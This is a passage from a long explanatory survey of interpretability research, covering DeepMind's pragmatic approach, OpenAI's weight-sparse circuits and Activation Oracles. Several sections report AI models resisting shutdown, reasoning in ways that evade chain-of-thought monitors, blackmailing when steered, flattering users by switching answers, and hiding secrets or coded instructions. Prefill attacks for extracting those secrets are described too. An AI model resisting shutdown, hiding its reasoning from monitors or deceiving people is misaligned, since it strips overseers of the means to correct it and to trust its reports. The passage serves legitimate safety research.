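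The team read the model's chain of thought and found a more ordinary explanation than self-preservation. The model had been told both to finish the maths problems and to allow the shutdown. It could not do both, and it sometimes put the maths first. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They stopped there, without using the more resource-intensive tools they had been prepared to try.

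Gemini's response to the new prompt shows that its resistance depended on how it ranked its instructions. This is weaker evidence about motives, since a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a firm enough instruction. The explanation may not apply to every model. Palisade, a research organisation that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not examine those models' internals, and could only speculate that models trained for coding might treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

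### When the reasoning is harder to read

In the Gemini study, the explanation came from the chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought becomes less reliable if a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, or can write it misleadingly.

OpenAI acknowledges in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chains of thought. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Researchers can probably still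 learn a lot from Astra's chain of thought, but they have less reason to trust it when the model might be trying to conceal something.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

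The DeepMind team had anticipated part of this in December 2025. It called detecting deception in models that reason in vectors "an extremely important problem", but thought researchers knew too little about such models to study them productively yet. Six months later, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined such a model in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma (and why it matters)*. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes by refining text over many steps and carries vectors as well as words from one step to the next. The team's parent group has also kept defending the use of chains of thought. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list norms around chains of thought among the group's highlights, and believe the group's work helped move the field away from views such as "chain of thought is often unfaithful".

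A researcher who couldn't read Gemini's reasoning could still have tested the clearer prompt, but would have needed another way to come up with the idea. Nanda says SAEs are good for this, when researchers don't know what is happening and need hypotheses to test. Learned decoders might also help. The case for both is therefore stronger for models with opaque reasoning than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Whether this is the bitter lesson

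Someone who accepts Sutton's argument could see SAEs as another elaborate method that lost because its designers built their own theory into it. An SAE assumes that an activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions, and networks may not work that way. The DeepMind team also used this theory to judge progress, relying on feature counts and reconstruction error, until a simpler method worked better on a practical task.

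But SAEs are also a general learning method. They learn from unlabelled data, and developers can make them larger with more computation. The methods that beat them relied more on human knowledge about the particular question. People had decided which prompts were harmful and had written the two prompts used to steer Sonnet. In these cases, a little human knowledge was more useful than a lot of computation. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones miss, but the DeepMind team sees no sign that the SAEs' error will disappear.

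Method minimalism favours whichever method works now and doesn't call for scale. A researcher who applied it to chess in 1997 would probably have chosen Deep Blue's approach over AlphaZero's. The team does say that time limits should be longer in areas where results take longer, such as developing new architectures. But it has no rule for deciding when to keep funding a method that performs worse today even though it improves with more computation. A research group considering learned decoders would have to measure that improvement separately.

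Scale indirectly helps the simple methods. Reading a chain of thought is informative only if the model can reason well in words, and prompts can test a hypothesis only if the model understands them. Pragmatic researchers therefore benefit without extra work whenever a developer releases a better model, as long as its reasoning remains readable.

### What the team does and does not recommend

The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and cannot rule out that it would succeed with enough time and investment. It thinks the next researcher deciding what to work on is more likely to have an impact by choosing a safety-related proxy task, but that some of the field should still do open-ended research.

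This advice depends on how researchers currently divide their time, which the team finds hard to judge. It has the impression that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science, but is less sure how many people are really trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone who expects AGI to take much longer could reasonably put more effort into basic science, although the team believes that frequent feedback speeds up research on any timescale. Leo Gao, who argues for pursuing full understanding, gives more weight to the value of success.

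### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that asking how research will have an impact can steer people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. He thought they would have done even worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Ngo also worried that much of AI safety had settled for modest improvements and stopped trying to understand intelligence at a fundamental level.

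Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from such improvements, and that they could add up to a large reduction in risk. Ngo later clarified that engineering work might also reduce risk, but said relying on it meant relying on luck. The post concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, but argues that researchers already do a lot of it because they enjoy it. That argument again depends on the team's uncertain estimate of what everyone else is doing. Examples such as Newton and Darwin don't help much with that estimate, because they leave out the curious people who found nothing.

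Another commenter doubted that simple methods would keep working. Prefill attacks are among the best ways to make current models reveal secrets, but a more capable model might notice that it hadn't written the start of its answer. The commenter suggested training a model organism to expect such attacks, then comparing them with methods that use activations. Someone replied that experiments designed to test one specific prediction were acceptable, but preferred to study problems that arise naturally in real models whenever possible. This division also makes sense for safety teams, which need tools for current models and some warning of when those tools will fail.

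In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects to judging interpretability by practical results at all. In yogesh's view, interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but compete with people who can use any method that improves a score. Projects survive if they improve the score, and eventually nobody asks whether they taught anyone how the model works. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit to either understanding the model or improving the score.

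The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. In one auditing exercise, researchers had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. Researchers can also test an explanation by predicting the result of an intervention. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests, and it does. Because such predictions can expose a false explanation, they give some protection to research aimed at understanding, though not to projects that need several years before they can make a prediction worth testing.

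The team's pragmatic approach later led it to research that did not examine model internals. By June 2026 it had become the Language Model Interpretability team, and it published *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, which compared only how models behaved. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had finished only pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. On tests of misalignment, unsafe answers, cheating and other behaviour, these models were remarkably similar to the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team concluded that SFT was a good place to try to change Gemini's behaviour, but did not claim that this applied to other companies' models. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety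 might be ineffective.

This is useful to a safety team but gives no information about mechanisms, which is roughly what yogesh predicted. However, Google DeepMind has not abandoned tools for looking inside models. In December 2025, three weeks after announcing the change of direction, it released *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to its public collection of SAEs, for other safety researchers to use.

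A more awkward problem for the method is that Jack Lindsey's group produced the method's best example without following it. The work on Sonnet began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. Optimising for the final result would have been a mistake here, since a researcher who searched for vectors that increased blackmail would have found some whether or not Sonnet had been hiding anything.

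A project led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey began even more loosely, with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. That gave them their first practical question to test, whether keeping the model's activations high along that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit might have ended the project before they found the direction.

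The DeepMind team accepts that exploration works well for Lindsey's group. It thinks this is because the group has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow and is often among the first to examine the internals of a new frontier model, where there are many easy discoveries. Most researchers work on models that others have already studied, so the team still advises them to set time limits on exploration. For a company with access to its own unreleased models, the same reasoning supports giving a few experienced people more freedom to explore.

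## OpenAI's sparse circuits and the case for full understanding

Neel Nanda once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of that hope is probably dead. A group at OpenAI led by Leo Gao still holds that hope. In November 2025, the group published circuits small enough to draw in full, obtained by changing how it trained the networks.

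Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that almost none of their weights are zero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. They may be hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. An SAE is meant to undo superposition after training, but its features may partly reflect its own design. Gao's group instead tried to prevent superposition during training.

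### Training, pruning and testing

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started each run with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places, so the network is less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

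The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, or single channels through which a layer reads or writes information. Each node has a switch mᵢ, which is 1 if the node belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Its activation xᵢ then becomes

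mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)μᵢ

where μᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. A node outside the circuit therefore stays at its average and carries no information about the prompt. Researchers call this mean ablation. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ determines how much each extra node costs. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

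A circuit that reaches this loss is sufficient for the task, since the rest of the network is no longer responding to the prompt. To test whether the circuit was also necessary, the researchers ablated it and left everything else running, and performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The prompts in this task differ only in the opening token, which is either `("` or `('`. The model has to supply the matching mark after the text of the string.

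Two neurons in the first layer process the opening token. One responds to both kinds of mark, so it works as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. An attention head later in the network then copies the type to the end of the string. The head gives each token t a weight aₜ and adds up the tokens' values vₜ:

output = Σₜ aₜvₜ, where aₜ is proportional to exp(q · kₜ)

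The query q comes from the current token, and the key kₜ comes from the token the head is reading. In this circuit, q is a positive constant, kₜ comes from the quote detector and vₜ comes from the quote type. The key is large at the opening mark, so most of the attention weight goes there and the output takes the sign of the quote type recorded there. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative output a closing single mark.

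The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. To check that the query was constant, the researchers fixed it at one value across all the pretraining data. This increased the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as deleting the query did. They also looked at what the nodes did outside the task. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings throughout the data, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere, though the researchers picked it as an unusually clear example.

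### Predicting a failure

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody had looked for. The circuit for counting brackets did this. In this task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. A detector bₜ is active at each opening bracket, and an attention head averages it over the n tokens so far:

depth signal = (1/n) Σₜ bₜ

A second head acts as a threshold, so the model writes two closing brackets only if the signal is strong enough. The signal is an average that shrinks as more text goes into it, so the model should fail to detect nesting in long lists. It did, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar capability. The researchers also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

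But this circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 connections to other parts, and the researchers' description omits further components with another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and their account of the one that tracks a variable's type is partial.

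### What sparsity costs

On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both measures, since there are more places to put those weights during training.

This partly fits Sutton's preference for general methods. Nobody designed the quote detector, and interpretability improved as the models grew. But more training data generally made the circuits larger, even as it improved the models' predictions. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge in 2026.

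Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, partly because of hardware. An H100, a chip for training AI models, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Scattered zeros make the fast units hard to use. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the computation needed, but they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones. A company that built its main product this way would fall far behind its competitors.

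The researchers therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" at each stage that translate activations between the two models in both directions. Part of the training has one model start a computation and the other finish it, and penalises any difference from the dense model's usual output. A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Changing the quote-type node from double to single made a four-layer dense model much more likely to produce a closing single quote. A similar change to a node involved in ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect.

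These experiments used two hand-picked nodes and a very small dense model, so they are only preliminary evidence that bridges could help explain existing systems. To save computation on a frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow, important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. Another option is to make part of a dense model sparse after training. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this for attention and reports circuits with up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

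### Gao's argument for understanding

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, the same month the DeepMind team explained its shift to safety tasks. He said in the comments that it was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each experiment reveals very little, and the results can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state, so programmers often see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model may behave well because it has good goals, or because it is scheming, hiding bad goals until it can act on them. Gao has no comparable example for scheming, but the bracket circuit shows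 the same advantage on a small scale. Tests on short lists would have suggested that the model could count brackets, and the mechanism gave researchers a reason to try long ones.

His other main reason is that AGI will probably look very different from today's models. If developers know why a safety method works, they can better judge whether it will keep working on a new kind of system, or at least get some warning before it fails. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI makes a similar point about reading the chain of thought, which it considers immediately useful but brittle if relied on entirely. It also calls sparse circuits "a very ambitious bet". The Alignment Research Center is making a similar bet by looking for mechanistic explanations that could help detect and correct misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director says this approach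 "attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on".

Gao also argues that ambitious work can get good feedback. Researchers can measure how good an explanation of a feature is by using it to predict the feature's activations, putting those predictions into the model, and seeing how much performance falls. They can measure a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model does, by replacing or swapping activations inside and outside the circuit.

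As evidence of progress, Gao compares his group's results with a 2022 study of indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit found in GPT-2 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. Gao says his group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group's ablation test is also slightly stricter, because it uses averages from all the pretraining data instead of the task's own prompts. But the 2022 study examined an existing model, while Gao's group trained new ones to be easier to understand. He acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models.

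Gao also admits that every current technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so they have to measure progress with weaker tests and move to stricter ones over time. But a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier circuits, and Gao says nobody wants to write papers with such results. He wants the field to reward rigour more, to give researchers a reason to use the stricter tests.

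### When a small circuit is the wrong one

Gao has a strict test in mind for circuits, called causal scrubbing. If researchers claim that two values of a node mean the same thing, exchanging them should not affect performance. If they claim that a node is irrelevant, replacing its value with one from any other text should not affect performance either, which is a harder test to pass than replacing it with an average. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully meet this standard.

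The weaker test can be seriously misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that they have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning algorithm to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

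In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun matching the first name. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model must have been using the first name, because it was also right on 81% of same-gender prompts. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits relied only on the second name and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

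A commenter who had seen similar problems in related work explained that this can happen because an algorithm allowed to ablate a very large number of nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel out in a way that produces the desired answer. More computation would not solve this, because a more thorough search for small circuits could also find more false ones. The commenter suggested testing circuits while ablating random subsets of the other nodes, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail.

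Drori's circuits differ slightly from OpenAI's because Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages. This produced smaller circuits, though Drori later thought averages might have been more faithful. Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. They make the 16-fold reduction less certain, since that figure depends on what pruning finds. They matter less for the bracket circuit, because OpenAI's researchers confirmed its predictions on the full model.

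### How much a person can understand

Even faithful circuits might be too numerous for anyone to use. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model. The commenter thought the more modest goal of looking up the relevant parts for each question was also unattainable, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer.

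Good approximate arguments might be enough, but even these are difficult to make about networks. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, and some attention heads reduce the likelihood of the answer that the rest of the network promotes. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call approximate arguments "ambitious" interpretability.

How damaging this is depends on what researchers want to know. They found the weakness in bracket counting by understanding one circuit, but to show that a model has no hidden goal, they would have to rule out every other place where one might be. Gao proposes working up from small models, starting with an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, then one of GPT-2. The commenter liked most of the field's research and wanted it to continue, so the two may disagree more about the goal than about what to work on.

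Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large networks have simple mechanisms to find. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a network to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can only work with much shorter explanations. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers would probably not have needed such a large model. Short explanations also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

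The sparse circuits, published six months later, address part of this criticism. One behaviour can have a short explanation even if the whole model cannot be compressed, and the bracket circuit revealed an unusual case instead of hiding it. But bracket matching follows a simple rule that people already knew, and a model's goals may not. When Gao announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

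Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from patterns of activity across many neurons, using methods similar to probes and steering vectors. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. It can be useful without a full explanation, but their point about unusual cases applies to it too, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more detail than a circuit does.

### When developers rely on a warning sign

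Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought that moving away from ambitious work would be risky. Many practical safety methods find a sign of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which raises the same worry as using interpretability tools in training. Using a detector to choose between models is less risky than training against it, but the commenter expected both to stop being useful eventually. Someone replied that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to monitor.

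The commenter argued that mechanistic understanding would let developers find and fix the cause of the problem instead of only selecting against its signs, which is a good reason to want it. The commenter also suggested that mechanistic tools might be harder to fool under the same pressure, but offered no test of this. Drori's false circuits are a reason for caution, because a pruning algorithm optimizing for a good score found convincing circuits that the model was not using.

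The commenter also counted a research agenda as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. The argument is therefore weaker for a team that wants results before AGI might arrive.

### Computation and researcher-days

Computers did most of the searching in OpenAI's project. Training found the mechanisms, and pruning isolated them. The researchers ran pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings. People wrote the 20 tasks and interpreted the results. They spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, removing leftover nodes, describing what the remaining nodes did and checking those descriptions with interventions. At that rate, nobody could work through a frontier model by hand. Gao and colleagues hope that AI systems will take over some of the interpretation, and think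 sparse circuits would give those systems simpler parts to describe.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, have automated a related job. Their software sets one nonzero weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model reads those passages and writes short programs that try to identify when the weight matters. The software tests each program f by restoring the weight only where f says that it matters:

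recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original model's loss, L₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight partly restored. A program succeeds if restoring the weight where the program returns "yes" recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. The program must also return "yes" on no more than half of the text, because one that always returned "yes" would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

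On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model from Drori, 1.5% for its dense counterpart, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Most weights failed even in the sparse models, and asking for more than about 100 candidate programs per weight did not help. A successful program identifies when a weight matters but not what it does, so it is much less informative than the account of the quote circuit.

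## Activation Oracles: training a model to answer questions about activations

If software describes a network one weight at a time, someone must still combine the descriptions to work out what the model has inferred. An Activation Oracle is a learned decoder that skips this work by answering a researcher's questions about the activations directly.

The idea comes from LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trained a decoder on questions about a model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Later decoders covered other narrow subjects, such as Transluce's work on what a model believes about its user. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues asked whether a single decoder could handle many kinds of question, including kinds it had never been trained on. Sam Marks, one of the project's two senior advisers,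 had argued in the debate over SAEs that internal tools matter most when nobody can collect labelled examples.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

The oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. A researcher runs the target on some text and records its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. If the researcher recorded three activations at layer 18 while running the target on a film review, the prompt could be "Layer 18:" followed by three placeholders and "Is this a positive sentiment?"

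The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other. At its layer 1 it has its own activation hᵢ at the i-th placeholder, and the researchers add the target's activation vᵢ to it:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing vᵢ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ makes it as long as the activation already there. If hᵢ has length 50 and vᵢ has length 400, the added vector has length 50. The oracle can therefore take vectors of very different lengths, including the difference between two activations, without anyone adjusting the scale. After the vector is added, the remaining layers run as usual and the oracle writes an answer.

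In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues replaced the oracle's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at layer 1, the activations' norms grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition. On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting the activations at layer 1 instead of layer 0, which LatentQA used, improved one test score by 11%.

Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. The researchers kept the copied weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights. This took about 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

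### A million examples

The training set has about one million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from web pages or chat logs and has to write the words that came just before or just after. This task, called context prediction, needs no human labeling, so the supply of examples is limited only by the amount of text available. Another 336,000 examples come from seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a sentence is in the present tense. The last 64,000 are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

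Only that last 6% looks much like the questions a safety researcher would want to ask. The researchers who trained the oracle hoped the other tasks would teach it to read activations in general, much as predicting ordinary text prepares a language model to answer questions.

### Secrets that a model will not tell

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. They had trained the oracles only on activations from these models as they were before the fine-tuning.

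One group of secrets came from a guessing game in which each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The researchers demanded the word from the model, which refused, and then gave its activations to the oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best specialised tool for reading a model's internals. That tool was based on the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end and lists the words the model would then predict. In the researchers' illustration, the oracle also described the model's goal of getting the user to guess the word.

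The advantage was smaller when the secret was a hidden instruction. A version of Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow a coded instruction, included with each request, without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions and the best internal tool 52%, but a prefill attack did better than both. On a third task, in which a model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, the oracle beat both the internal tools and the prefill attack.

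The specialised tools came from earlier work on the same models. Their developers had built a separate pipeline of up to four steps for each task and tuned it by hand. The oracle needed one question, though the researchers wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts.

The fourth test was to describe what fine-tuning had changed. The researchers trained six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each model and its original version the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle received only the difference and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent then read ten of the oracle's answers, talked to both models and guessed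 what the training had been about.

Agents using the oracle scored about 2 out of 5, as did agents using a specialised tool for comparing models. The tool's developers had tuned it over roughly 100 trial runs. Agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was bad. A higher score may not have been possible, because only one of the six models showed much misbehaviour outside its subject.

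These results support the paper's claim that oracles were the best method, or tied for best, on three of the four tasks. They also show how unreliable a single answer can be, since one oracle named the right word only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express doubt.

They also warn that oracles may be the wrong tool for many everyday problems. In an informal trial, Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own answer worked about as well, so a pragmatic researcher would just ask those questions.

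### The evidence that oracles improve with scale

The developers' appeal to the bitter lesson depends on one finding, that oracles improve with more training data and more varied data. Anthropic, where several of the developers work, stresses this finding in its summary of the research. Such improvement would be a good reason to fund oracles even where a simpler tool is better today.

The researchers measured this by adding one kind of data at a time. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on biographies of 100 invented people that gave each person a favourite food, sport and so on. They then showed the model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for the facts about that person.

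| Training data | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | About 5% of facts about invented people correct (open models) |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Roughly level with the best internal tools on the three kinds of secret |
| System-prompt questions and classification | 400,000 | Better than system-prompt questions alone in most tests |
| All three kinds, reduced in number | 400,000 | Better on most measures than two kinds with the same number of examples (Qwen3-8B only) |
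| All three kinds | 1,000,000 | Best in 10 of 12 pairings of model and test; about 14% of facts about invented people correct |

The curve generally rises, but most of its steps change both the amount and the variety of data. Only the two experiments on Qwen3-8B separate them. Replacing some labelled questions with context prediction helped when the total was fixed at 400,000 examples, and increasing the total to a million with the same mixture helped again. The evidence on quantity alone is therefore two points on one small model, which is too little to predict the effect of training on ten million examples.

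More data and more varied data didn't always help. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% of the facts about invented people right, but it did about as well with the smallest training set as with the largest. The researchers also tried adding questions about SAE features, using about 45,000 feature descriptions that cost roughly $1,000 to generate. This made the data more varied, but it barely improved results on the hidden-behaviour tests and slightly lowered some scores, so they left those questions out.

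Choices unrelated to scale sometimes mattered as much as scale did. In the guessing game, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% when given a single activation from the point where the model's reply begins. The higher score matched that of an oracle trained on the full training set and given the whole prompt. In a real audit, the auditors don't know the secret in advance, so they can't tell which position works best.

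### Text inversion

An oracle might also score well without detecting what the target model concluded. With the message about the trench and the trowel, it might recover the words from the activations and infer "archaeologist" itself, whether or not the target had. This is text inversion, and Activation Oracles are heavily trained to do it, since recovering nearby words is the task in 60% of their training examples.

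A researcher can rule out the possibility that an oracle is only recovering nearby text by asking a question that the text does not answer. The guessing game does this because the secret word is stored in the model's weights and never appears in the prompt. The test on invented people does too. Millicent Li and colleagues designed it for this purpose after suspecting that earlier decoders were only recovering text, and on their version those decoders did little better than chance. Activation Oracles scored only 14%, but the fine-tuned models may not have stored the facts very firmly. Those models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. The hidden-instruction test is less clear because the prompt contains the instruction in code, and an oracle that recovered the code might be able to decode it.

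Even when text inversion is ruled out, an oracle may make inferences that the target model did not. In an example from Anthropic's summary, the target represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might put those clues together itself, so its answer would reflect its own inference instead of what the target represents. A linear probe or an SAE has less capacity to do this. Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders restrict the decoder by making it answer from a short list of concepts. An Activation Oracle has no such restriction, and it doesn't show how it reached its answer.

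### Trying oracles on safety tasks

In early 2026, researchers supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan tried to do safety work with the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They described the results in a post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, and later in a paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

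They first complained that the oracle's answers were vague. They asked it 77 questions about a model's reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems, and an AI judge rated about half of the answers vague or generic. When they pushed for detail, the oracle often made it up. For example, when they asked about a problem on arranging plates around a table, it described arranging the letters of "BANANA".

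The researchers then designed three tasks where text inversion could not help, and the oracles did little or no better than chance on all three.

One task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model started writing it. The oracle kept outputting "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

Another was to detect sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to suit the user. The researchers found prompts on which Qwen3 32B switched its answer when the user hinted at a preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the hint. In a test with only 20 prompts, the oracle used activations from the whole reply to separate these replies from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

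The remaining task compared identical words in different contexts. The model received either a complete problem, such as one giving the length and width of a swimming pool, or a version missing essential information. Its reasoning on both versions shared some phrases, such as "That means we only need to". The researchers gave the oracle activations from those phrases alone and asked whether information was missing. An oracle reading the model's state should have answered differently in the two cases. It gave the same answer for 53 of 54 phrases, and it never identified what was missing.

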